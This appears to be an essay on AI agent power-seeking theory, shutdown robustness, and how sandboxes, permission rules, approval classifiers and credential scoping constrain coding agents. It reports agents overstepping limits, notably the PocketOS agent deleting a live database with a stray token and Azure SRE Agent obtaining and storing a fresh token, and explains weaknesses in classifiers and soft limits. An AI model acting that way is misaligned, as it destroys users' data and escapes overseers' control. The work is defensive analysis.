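Whether the credential is worth taking for most goals depends on how many options it opens relative to the alternatives. It always opens 15 end states, but it is worth taking for 75% of goals when there are few alternatives and for under 4% when there are hundreds. POWER at the start depends instead on the absolute number of options. An agent with ten ways to stop has almost as much POWER as one that can take the credential, even though stopping is better for most of its possible goals.

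Pruning can therefore remove the incentive to acquire a particular resource while stopping remains the wrong choice for most goals. An agent can't take a credential that isn't there, whatever its goal. But if it has one way to stop and four ways to finish, stopping is still wrong for four goals in five. Stopping is also wrong for most goals, though the proportion varies, when any agent has one way to stop and at least two useful things it could do instead.

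In this example, disfavouring "stop" only means that the agent would rather do something than nothing, which is what its users want. It becomes a safety problem when someone tries to stop the agent and the agent can interfere. Turner and colleagues include this condition when they write that agents maximising average reward would generally prevent people from deactivating them "if physically possible". If the operating system can end the agent's process from outside the sandbox, and no action available to the agent interferes with this, the agent cannot act on a preference to keep running.

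Discounting can lower the 75% figure. Suppose the rewards are again uniform and going through the credential takes one extra step. The agent then takes the credential only if the best of the 15 rewards behind it, multiplied by γ, exceeds all five others. This has probability 0.75 × γ⁵, which is about 71% when γ is 0.99 and 44% when γ is 0.9.

A finer description of the states matters less here. If the state also records whether the agent holds the credential at the end, stopping and finishing normally each become two end states. There are then 25 end states, 20 of which require the credential, so the figure rises from 75% to 80%. This small change fits Turner's suggestion that reasonable encodings give similar predictions. Including a full log of the agent's actions in the state would have a much larger effect, because the number of end states would then depend on how many routes lead to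 each outcome.

Turner and colleagues also define a version of POWER that accounts for options an agent does not know about. It uses the policy the agent would actually follow for each goal instead of the best possible one. In the example with uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2 by this measure, and an agent that knows about everything except the credential has 5/6. If that agent discovers the credential, its POWER rises to 20/21 without any change to its permissions.

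### When the environment changes slightly

Developers often test an agent with one set of permissions and deploy it with another. Gunter and colleagues asked whether an agent that does not resist shutdown in one environment will also not resist it in a similar one. They represent shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can never leave once it enters. In their first result, an environment is safe if every policy within some margin of optimal reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average.

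They proved that a sufficiently similar environment is then also safe, with a limit of N + 1 steps and a margin half as wide. The result requires that no other state in the new environment closely resembles a safe one.

Their counterexample shows why this condition is needed. They replace shutdown with a state in which the agent "plays dead", which is almost exactly like shutdown except that one action gives the agent a small chance of leaving at each step. If the chance is one in a thousand, an agent that keeps trying will take a thousand steps on average to leave. The two environments are very close, yet no nearly optimal policy in the new one ever reaches real shutdown. A comparable case for a coding agent would be a process that exits but leaves behind a scheduled job that restarts it.

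To decide whether adding a permission is a small change, we need their measure of distance. For a state s in one environment and a state s′ in the other, it is

d(s, s′) = the maximum, over all actions a, of [c_R × (difference in reward) + c_T × (distance between the next states)]

The weights c_R and c_T add up to 1. If the next states are uncertain, the second term is the average distance between them under the matching that makes this average smallest. The distance between two environments is the largest distance between any state and its closest counterpart in the other environment.

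The formula assumes that both environments have the same actions, so we cannot use it directly to compare an agent that has a tool with one that lacks it. But a language model can still write the forbidden command, so we can keep the actions the same by treating that command as an action that always fails.

Because the formula takes the maximum over actions, the effect of one new permission isn't diluted even if a thousand other actions work as before. A simplified version of the coding example has two states, Repaired and Live. Live gives a reward of 1 at every step, Repaired gives none, and we set c_T to 0.9. Before the permission is granted, the push command fails and leaves the agent in Repaired. Afterwards, it takes the agent to Live. The distance between the two environments is 0.9 on a scale where the maximum is 1.

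A reviewer who approves one request in twenty reduces this distance only to about 0.31, because the agent can keep asking. At one approval in a thousand, it falls to about 0.01. By this measure, a permission is a small change if it rarely works, or if it only adds near-duplicates of what the agent could already reach, such as a second copy of a file it can read. A permission that makes a new kind of outcome reachable is usually a large change.

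The theorem probably cannot cover such a permission. Gunter and colleagues warn that a "sufficiently small" change may have to be extremely small, and their proof needs a direct correspondence between groups of equivalent states in the two environments. An agent's good behaviour without the permission therefore does not guarantee that it will accept shutdown once it has the permission, although it still might.

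Their second result may be more useful for language models, because it concerns one fixed policy and doesn't assume that the policy is nearly optimal. It bounds how fast the probability of eventually shutting down can fall as the environment changes. They measure this change by how far the model's representations of its inputs move and how much the transition probabilities change. Their example of a small change is rewording a request from "How can I copy" a file to "copy" it.

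Adding a permission could affect both parts, because a new tool description in the prompt changes the representations and the command now has a different result. If a command used to lead with certainty to one state and now leads with certainty to another, the measure increases by 2, since one probability drops from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1. The measure includes this full amount however rarely the model would use the command. An earlier step in the proof weights each change by the probability that the model takes the action, so a permission that the model almost never uses may have little effect on its behaviour.

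Developers can estimate the starting probability for this result by running the model many times in a sandbox. The bound may still be too weak to allow more than tiny changes. It may also become less useful as models improve, because a more capable model is better at telling a test from a real deployment, and its representations of the two will be further apart.

Both results also define safety narrowly, so an agent that resists shutdown for a while and then gives in can count as safe. Under the first definition, any environment becomes safe if every action carries a small chance of shutdown, which Gunter and colleagues acknowledge is not an adequate solution. Developers who add a permission that opens new outcomes therefore have good reason to test the agent again with that permission and to look at what it does before it shuts down.

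## How sandboxes, permission rules and approval prompts limit a coding agent

Several programs enforce a coding agent's permissions at different points between the model's output and the command's effect. Some delete arrows from the agent's graph, while others only make an arrow less likely to succeed. The push in the auth.ts example passes through most of these programs.

### From a proposed command to its result

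Suppose that Claude Code has repaired auth.ts and the model proposes a command that pushes the new code to the company's repository. The user has turned on the sandbox and left the agent in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic, the command then goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code compares the command with the user's permission rules. A matching deny rule blocks it, and a matching ask rule sends it to the user. A matching allow rule can let a command run without further review, but not if the command needs new internet hosts, as this push does.
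2. If no rule settles the matter, Claude Code approves most actions that only read and most file edits inside the project folder. A push is neither, so it goes to the classifier.
3. The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's earlier tool calls and the proposed command, including the hosts that the command will contact. It approves or blocks the command.
4. After an approval, the operating system runs the command inside the sandbox, whose limits apply until the command finishes.
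5. The model receives the command's output or the reason for a block. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

By default, the classifier lets the agent push to almost any branch of the repository it is working in, unless the push would, for example, overwrite shared history or expose secrets. It blocks releases to a live service unless the user has specifically authorised them. In the example, the default rules therefore barely restrict the arrow from Repaired to Shared and put a soft limit on the arrow from Shared to Live.

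### What each layer controls

Claude Code's sandbox relies on isolation features of the operating system, which Anthropic lists as Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Sandboxed commands can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. The same limits apply to every process that a command starts. Because the operating system checks what the running program does, the boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". The sandbox also prevents commands from changing Claude Code's settings files, since a command that could edit them could give the agent more permissions and so more available actions.

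This sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in file tools follow permission rules, and tools from other providers run outside the sandbox. Anthropic advises users who want to put all of these behind one boundary to run the whole program in a container or similar environment.

A container is an isolated group of processes that shares its host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, whereas a virtual machine has its own kernel. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs an agent such as Claude Code in a small virtual machine. The agent can have administrator rights inside the virtual machine because the boundary is outside it and doesn't depend on the agent's permissions inside. Deleting the sandbox deletes the virtual machine and everything stored in it.

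Isolation can also change during a session. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex first uses network access and any necessary secrets to prepare a container. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent starts work. The agent can use the software downloaded during setup, but it can't download anything else while the network is disconnected.

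Network rules work by forcing connections through a point where their destinations can be checked. On Linux, a sandboxed command in Claude Code has no network connection of its own and must go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each host's name against a list of allowed hosts, which starts empty. In auto mode, the model lists the hosts that a command needs, and approval lets only that command connect to them. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

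Permission rules check the form of a command before it runs, so a rule against pushing does not block other ways to reach Shared. In Claude Code, deny rules apply in every mode, even the one that skips ordinary approval prompts.

A user can also set a limit in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to push code, and the classifier will block matching actions. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic tells users who need a hard guarantee to write a deny rule.

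An approval prompt leaves the decision to a person, who must judge what the command will do and whether the task calls for it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they make these decisions. Their decisions depended on the scope and risk of the action, its fit with the task, their familiarity with the agent, and the environment it ran in. Many were unsure what the agent was doing beyond the outputs and changes they could inspect.

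The classifier described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* makes the same judgement automatically, in two stages. The first stage quickly decides whether to block or allow a command and errs towards blocking. If it decides to block, the second stage reasons about the same information before making the final decision. The classifier does not receive the agent's own explanations, because they could lead it to approve a dangerous command.

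Codex has a similar option called Auto-review, in which a second agent answers approval requests instead of the user. It reviews only actions that already need approval, and OpenAI says it changes the reviewer without granting new permissions.

### Defaults in three products

The three products start from different settings. The table gives the defaults for a coding session on the user's own machine.

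| Product | Isolation | Files that commands can change | Network | Who decides about exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | None unless the user turns on the sandbox | Any that the user can change, subject to review | Open, subject to review | The classifier |
| Codex | Operating-system sandbox | The project folder and temporary folders | Off | The user |
| Docker Sandboxes | Small virtual machine | The virtual machine's own files, the project folder and a folder of shared agent skills | Only destinations that the network policy allows | Nobody during the session; the policy applies |

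Until August 2026, Claude Code's default was to ask the user before most edits and commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the new default for individual and team plans, and later versions extended it to all plans for sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. In the newest versions, sessions that run without a user present start in manual mode. In these sessions, Claude Code blocks any action that needs approval unless the user has set up a rule or another program to approve it.

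In Codex, the user reviews approval requests by default. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its page on permissions, recommends starting most tasks in the mode that asks for approval before Codex acts outside the workspace. *Agent approvals & security* adds that Codex suggests read-only access for folders without version control, where mistakes are harder to undo. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), an independent guide, reports that in August OpenAI removed a stricter setting, which made Codex ask before running any command that could change something, even inside the sandbox.

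Each product would limit the same push differently. In Claude Code, the classifier would normally approve it. Codex would stop and ask the user for approval, because a push needs network access. In Docker Sandboxes, the push could succeed only if the network policy allowed connections to the repository's host.

### Hard and soft limits

Whether a layer is a hard or a soft limit often depends on its settings:

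| Layer | Hard limit if | Soft limit if |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox or virtual machine | The agent has no way to run a command outside it | The agent can ask to run a command outside it |
| Network rules | The proxy refuses every unlisted host | A person or classifier can approve an unlisted host |
| Permission rules | A deny rule covers every route to the state | An ask rule sends the action to a person |
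| Approval prompts | Never | Always |
| Classifiers | Never | Always |

In Codex's default setup, the agent can ask to go beyond its sandbox, so states outside it remain reachable. Claude Code similarly lets the agent ask to rerun a command outside the sandbox if it failed inside. Users and administrators can turn this option off, and commands the sandbox covers then cannot run outside it.

Turning off approval prompts can reduce what an agent can reach. If a Codex user keeps the sandbox but turns off all approval prompts, the agent can no longer get permission to act outside the sandbox. If the user turns off the sandbox too, the agent has full access to the machine.

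Claude Code's classifier has a category called "hard denies", which covers actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve these actions. Despite its name, the category is a soft limit in the sense used here, because a model must first recognise that an action belongs to it. A hard limit works only while the software enforcing it is running. By default, for example, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if the sandbox can't start, although an administrator can make the program exit instead.

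Since the theorems count any state that the agent has some chance of reaching, even a very strict reviewer leaves the reachable set unchanged. It does lower values, however. When the goal was to have the code live and γ was 0.9, Repaired was worth 8.1 with the push arrow and 0 without it. Now suppose that a reviewer approves one request in twenty and that the agent can ask again at every step. The value V of Repaired then satisfies

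V = 0.9 × (0.05 × 9 + 0.95 × V)

which gives about 2.8. The agent keeps about a third of the original value, and asking is still its best action. If γ is 0.99 it keeps 84%, because waiting costs less.

The other two goals still favour the same actions. An agent that values only Repaired should stay there, and one that values only Shared should ask. A cap of three requests lowers the value of Repaired under the Live goal to about 1.0, which is still more than the agent would get by giving up. This ranking would change only if a refusal reduced the agent's reward, for instance by ending a session in which it was already earning some.

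A soft limit can therefore prevent most of the outcomes an agent has incentives to pursue, without removing those incentives. Its protection depends on how often the reviewer decides correctly.

### How often people and classifiers catch dangerous commands

Anthropic published two comparisons of manual approval and auto mode when it changed the default. It was testing its own product and used the results to justify the change.

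A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

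The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. That leaves 110 commands, about one in ten, that both allowed. If each tester had also checked the commands the classifier allowed, the share caught would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the decline, and would fit with Claude Code users approving 97% of permission prompts in real use. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they do scrutinise some of its requests.

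The result for humans may not apply to an engineer protecting a real database, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad approval. Knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful, though. The experiment also didn't measure how often the classifier blocks harmless commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

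*How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives that missing figure for an earlier version of the classifier. On 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic's staff, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The same version let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had attempted something dangerous that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it might take a request to clean up a proposed change as permission to overwrite shared history.

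Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and advises against using it in place of that review on critical systems. I agree, because I think the experiment supports using the classifier over a distracted reviewer, who may be the more common kind, but not over a careful one.

Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, the agent took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database.

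This evidence comes from actual work, but Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random. People who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier tasks, which would raise the first figure even if both forms of review worked equally well. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure how common serious harm is across all sessions.

Some independent evidence also suggests that people are weak reviewers. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants approved each action, relied on automated review or wrote a policy in advance. The written policies blocked less overreach than the other two methods, and a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

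OpenAI reports similar results for its own reviewer, Auto-review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex at OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them within the sandbox, and Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer approach in four cases and asked the user in three. Auto-review also refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

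They add that they do not expect systems of this kind to give deterministic guarantees, and that Auto-review does not defend against a model that strategically hides its intentions. In the snapshot, Auto-review never examined 93% of the actions, so the sandbox itself had to prevent those from causing serious harm.

### How many deployed agents document isolation

Claude Code and Codex have unusually detailed documentation. For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues found public evidence of sandboxing or virtual machines for only 9 of 30 agents, mostly developer tools and browser agents. They found no documented guardrails of any kind for nine of the 30. Seven of the 13 enterprise agents had documentation of guardrails that customers could set up, but none of sandboxing or containment.

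These counts cover only what developers had disclosed by the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, and some may have isolation that their developers never described. An agent with a short list of tools may need less isolation than one with a full command line. The counts might also overstate how much isolation is in use, because a documented sandbox can be off by default, as it is in Claude Code.

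The index also found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. It found none for four others, including IBM watsonx and HubSpot Breeze, even though they can act without supervision. People may have no way to stop such agents from outside, and without one, an agent's preference to keep running could be harmful.

### Code that people run later

Even a perfect sandbox must let a coding agent write code, and someone usually runs that code later, outside the sandbox and with more access than the agent had. The graph of the auth.ts example left out the developer, who might read the repaired file, push it and run the release script. The agent's code would then go live even if the agent had no key to the repository.

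An agent's permissions are the actions it may take directly, while its authority is everything it can cause, either directly or through other programs and people. A sandbox mainly restricts permissions. Once the graph includes the developer, stopping in the Repaired state has some probability of leading to the Shared state, and what the agent wrote before stopping affects what happens in Shared.

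The code in question includes more than the program the user asked for. Docker lists several kinds of project file that can run automatically during ordinary work:

- Build files run when someone builds or installs the program.
- Git hooks, which are scripts attached to the version-control tool Git, run when someone saves or uploads changes.
- Configuration files for automated testing run after an upload.
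- Editor settings can start tasks when someone opens the project.

Docker advises users to review these files after a session as they would a contribution from a stranger. Its default setup shares the project folder with the agent, so changes appear on the user's machine immediately. In an optional clone mode, the agent works on a private copy, and its changes reach the user's machine only when the user fetches them. Claude Code's sandbox and Codex make Git hooks read-only.

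None of these protections covers ordinary source code, because the agent has to change it. Claude Code's classifier also skips most edits inside the project folder, because people can review them through version control. But it checks some changes when the agent tries to commit or push them, including code that would send secrets elsewhere when run. By default, it also blocks the agent from merging a change that no person has approved.

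Human review is therefore the main limit on what the code does, and it is a soft one. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Gao and colleagues that found that proposed changes co-written by AI received fewer recorded comments and reviews than purely human ones, and that developers merged them faster. The AI co-written changes may have been simpler, so this does not prove that the reviewers were careless. But if review is lax, a tighter sandbox will not make up for it, because the code leaves the sandbox with the user's consent.

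## Credentials and agents inside company systems

The developer in the auth.ts example has two keys on the machine, one for the company's code repository and one for its public server. The graph gave the repository key one arrow, for pushing code, and the server key one arrow, for running the release script. A real key usually adds many more arrows, because it lets its holder do whatever the identity behind it is permitted to do. If the repository key belongs to the developer's own account, its holder may also be able to delete old versions of the code, read the company's other projects and change who has access to them.

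Some identities can also assign rights or create further credentials. This makes access harder to remove, because an agent that has created a second key for itself keeps its access when someone withdraws the first. Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft product that diagnoses and repairs problems in cloud systems. According to Microsoft's setup guidance, whoever installs it needs the right to assign roles across a whole cloud subscription, but the agent's own identity should afterwards have only the rights its work requires. An agent that kept the installer's rights could give itself new roles.

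In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude Code to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the account, and the classifier detected the mismatch. The agent may not have been seeking power, since the administrative role includes billing access and would have satisfied the request, and hurried people take the same shortcut. But if the session had permission to assign that role, the agent's reachable set included full control of the account from the start, even though the task needed only read access.

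### The PocketOS deletion

A coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, needed only one request to the company's infrastructure provider, Railway, and no classifier or reviewer intervened. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

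According to a report collected by the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, so it searched the code and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. By Crane's account, PocketOS had created this token to add and remove internet domain names, but Railway accepted it for any operation, including deleting live data, and asked for no confirmation. Railway also stored the backups in the volume that the agent deleted.

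VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that some customers lost access to reservations and records, and that Railway later said it had recovered the data. Most of the details come from Crane, who blamed both Cursor and Railway. The agent's "confession" adds little evidence, because a model's later explanation may not describe what caused its behaviour. Railway's statement does support the central claim that the data had gone.

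The deletion is a poor example of keeping options open, since most goals at PocketOS would have required the database. The search for the token fits the theorems better, because the token let the agent take an action it otherwise could not. A token with narrower permissions would have blocked that action, whatever the agent's reasons. In the earlier illustration with twenty end states, a credential that opened 15 of them was worth taking for 75% of goals. If it had opened only one, the figure would have been about 17%.

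### Permission and authority

A list of the agent's tools would not have revealed this danger. A coding agent's tools typically include ones for reading files and running commands, and neither tool's description mentions a database. The distinction between permission and authority in Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* explains the gap. If Alice has permission to read a file and sends the text to Bob, he has the authority to read it even though he lacks permission. His authority depends on Alice's permissions, on whether she may communicate with him, and on how she behaves.

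An auditor can ignore behaviour and assume that every program might do anything it has permission to do. Miller and Shapiro point out that, when asked whether a program could affect something, this method can only give a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Information about how some programs behave can turn a "maybe" into a "no". For example, a coding agent may have no key to the public server but be able to send code to a release service that has one. An auditor who knows nothing about the service has to assume that the agent may have authority over the server. If the auditor learns that the service publishes only code signed by a particular engineer, they can conclude that the agent's authority is much smaller. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, later proposed formal definitions, including separate bounds for what a program can do now and what it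 may eventually be able to do.

Authority can also come from more than one source. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates code) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The staff gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics in a file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

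The user had no permission to change the billing file, but he could run the compiler and give it a file name. This was enough to put the loss of the billing records in his reachable set. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own licence and the user's. The compiler had no way to specify which one to use for a given file.

His solution was to pass the compiler a capability, which both identifies a file and grants access to it. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two ways to copy a file on a Unix system. "cp" receives two file names, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. With "cat", the user's shell can open the two files first and pass them to the program, which needs no other access.

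An agent that uses its own identity to act for everyone in a company is in the same position as the compiler. An employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll records could ask the agent to summarise them. The agent's list of tools would be the same for every user, so inspecting the list would not reveal that this employee had gained access to the payroll.

### When an auditor can calculate how rights spread

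An audit must also cover rights that an agent does not yet have but could acquire. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this problem with a table called an access matrix. Each row represents a subject, such as a user or a running program, each column represents an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Commands change the table, typically by checking that certain rights are present and then adding a right, deleting one, or creating a new subject or object. In one example, Sam creates two files and gives Joe the right to run one and read the other.

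The safety question is whether some sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that did not contain it before. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system and every starting table. Their proof uses Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, whose rights over itself record the symbol in that cell.
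2. Ownership links each subject to the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
3. A further right marks the machine's position on the tape and its internal state.
4. Each step of the machine becomes a command that changes these rights.

The right representing the machine's final state then appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it will reach its final state, so none can decide the safety question.

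As Miller and Shapiro note, the result shows only that safety is undecidable under some sets of rules, though people often misread it as saying that safety is never decidable. Harrison and colleagues stress that an auditor may still be able to prove a particular system safe. They also found an algorithm that decides safety for systems in which every command performs a single operation, but such systems can't even include a command that creates a file and records its owner. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper, one of them in a proof about how hard it is to decide safety for these single-operation systems.

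If the rules do not allow new subjects or objects to be created, the question is always decidable, but the time required probably grows exponentially with the size of the table. The power-seeking theorems assume a finite number of states, so in principle an algorithm can always find the reachable set in the environments they cover, though this may be of little practical help to a large company.

This means no auditing tool can correctly determine, for every company's access rules, whether an agent could obtain a certain right. A company can still choose rules simple enough to check. The answer also depends on whom the auditor trusts. Harrison and colleagues recommend deleting reliable subjects from the table before the test. Otherwise, almost any system would fail the test because an administrator could hand out the right.

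The take-grant model is a set of rules that an auditor can check quickly. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, traces it to a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in 1976. It represents a system as a graph whose arrows carry rights, and Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out its four rules:

- Take: a subject with a "take" right over something can acquire any right that thing has.
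- Grant: a subject with a "grant" right over something can give it any right the subject has.
- Create: a subject can make a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can give up rights that it has.

The PocketOS file contained the token, so we can model the file as an object with full rights over the live database. The agent could read the file, which amounts to a "take" right over it. Applying the take rule once then gives the agent full rights over the database.

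Rights can also travel against the direction of an arrow. Suppose a release service has a "take" right over an agent, while the agent has no rights over the service. The service can write to the public server. If the two cooperate, the agent can still get write access:

1. The agent creates a new folder and gives itself "take" and "grant" rights over it.
2. The service takes the "grant" right over the folder from the agent.
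3. The service grants the folder its own right to write to the server.
4. The agent takes that right from the folder.

Bishop concludes that when two subjects cooperate, neither the direction of an arrow nor the choice between "take" and "grant" matters. An auditor can therefore treat subjects connected by such arrows as one group with common rights. To check whether an agent could obtain a right, the auditor looks for a path of suitable arrows from something that already has it. This takes time proportional to the size of the graph, even if subjects can create unlimited new objects.

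A related test is whether a subject can steal a right, meaning acquire it without any original holder granting it. The PocketOS agent could, because reading a file doesn't require another subject's cooperation. The agent in the release service example could not, because the service has to carry out the third step. An ordinary release program would do this only if someone had written it to. Another AI agent might do it if asked, so the assumption of cooperation becomes more realistic as companies connect agents to one another.

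Bishop also distinguishes the spread of rights from the spread of information. A program with permission to read a secret file can copy its contents into a shared folder, where another program can read them without gaining a right to the original. But if the contents include a password, the second program can use it to gain new rights.

Few company systems follow exactly these four rules, because company systems also have expiry dates, approvals and conditions on who may do what. The doctoral thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* concluded that the model needs extensions before it can help find security flaws in existing systems. The model is quick to analyse because it is simple, so a company that wants to audit its agents' access has a reason to keep its rules for passing on rights few and uniform.

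### Measuring what a login opens up

Another approach is to estimate from an agent's behaviour how much each action affects its future. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, used a quantity called empowerment:

Empowerment = the average, over the states s that the agent visits, of I(a; s* | s)

Here a is the agent's action in state s, and s* is its state a random number of steps later, with nearer steps more likely. I is the mutual information between a and s*, the average of log [P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s)], which measures how much knowing the action helps to predict the future state. If we ignore the random delay, an agent that chooses at random between two actions with different results has an empowerment of 1 bit. With four such actions it has 2 bits, and if every action has the same result it has 0 bits.

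Empowerment depends on what the agent does. An agent that always takes the same action scores zero, however many others are available. By contrast, POWER assumes the best policy for each goal, and the reachable set includes everything the agent could bring about. The measures are still related, because an agent's empowerment sets a minimum for its average reward across goals if rewards are spread uniformly over states and some further assumptions hold.

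A website has too many possible states to calculate empowerment directly, so Song and colleagues built an estimator called EELMA, which learns from recordings of agents at work. It converts each page and action into a list of numbers that represents its content, then learns to pick out the page the agent later reached from a set that includes pages from other recordings. It scores each candidate twice, once using only the current page and once using the page and the agent's action. The difference between the scores estimates how much the action reveals about the future. In two small text games where Song and colleagues could also calculate empowerment directly, the estimates and the direct calculations ranked states in much the same order, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94.

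For their test of credentials, they changed a simulated shop's administration site so that the agent started logged out. It had to find a username and password on another page and log in before starting its task. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in on 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini did not log in on any of its 182 runs, nor did GPT-4o without memory on any of its 20.

Across the 182 runs of the agent that could log in, typing valid login details averaged an estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 bits for invalid ones. The estimator received no information about rewards or which actions were important. Most of the evidence comes from passwords, where valid entries averaged 0.154 bits and invalid ones −0.112. The difference for usernames was not statistically significant, and the agent typed only 22 invalid usernames.

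Song and colleagues suggest that a monitor could use such scores to notice when an agent gains access to a restricted area, without a predefined list of dangerous actions. But the task in the experiment required a login, and the prompt told the agent where to find the passwords, so the result does not show an agent seeking access it was not meant to have. Song and colleagues also say that high empowerment does not necessarily mean an agent is seeking power.

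The estimates are also imprecise. Mutual information cannot be negative, so the estimate of −0.094 is off by at least that much, which is about a third of the figure for valid logins. In a simulated customer service test, smaller models scored higher because they made varied but invalid tool calls, which produced many different error messages. Empowerment also does not measure influence on other agents' beliefs and decisions, which is much of what Miller and Shapiro call authority.

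An audit of the access graph can overstate risk because the graph includes transfers of rights that nobody would ever carry out. A score of this kind can miss risks, since the estimator can't assess an action until agents have taken it in the recordings. For example, it couldn't have assessed the use of the PocketOS token until an agent had used one like it. A company would do better to limit credentials using the graph and use behavioural scores to detect what the graph missed.

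### Narrowing credentials in Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft redesigned Azure SRE Agent after several incidents that involved no attacker. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026) describes an early test in which the agent's short-lived token for GitHub, a code-hosting service, expired. The agent read the source code of the program that controlled it and worked out how to get a new token. It asked a researcher to complete the login, then saved the new token to a file, along with a refresh token that could get more. An auditor would have missed this route if they had trusted the researcher not to pass on access and had therefore left the researcher out of the access matrix, the table of who can access what.

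On another occasion, the agent found a credential in a customer's code. It quoted the credential in its report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. This left copies in two places that nobody would think to check when replacing old credentials.

The redesigned system combines four common ways of narrowing a credential:

| Measure | In Azure SRE Agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
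| Task scope | A credential covers one approved operation at one destination | A harmful use of that operation |
| Short lifetime | Credentials for tool calls work once; the agent's identity tokens last about an hour | Anything the agent can do before they expire |
| Separate identity | Each agent has its own account, with rights over resources that the customer selects | Everything that account may do |
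| Broker | A separate program adds the real key to outgoing requests | Requests that the broker accepts |

Giving a credential a short lifetime does little to prevent a single destructive action. The PocketOS agent took nine seconds to delete the database, well within the lifetime of a key that expires after an hour. Expiry is more useful when someone steals a key or an agent stores one for later. Giving an agent its own identity lets the company withdraw the agent's rights without locking out an employee, and tell from its records which of them acted.

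The broker is the largest change. The agent's commands run in a small virtual machine, where ordinary programs such as Git request a credential in the usual way. According to Microsoft, they receive a handle, a stand-in that has no value anywhere else. When a request leaves the virtual machine, a proxy checks that the handle matches the current tool call, the destination and the approved operation, and only then adds a real short-lived credential. Like Hardy's capability, the handle ties permission to a particular object, so a handle for one repository does not work for another.

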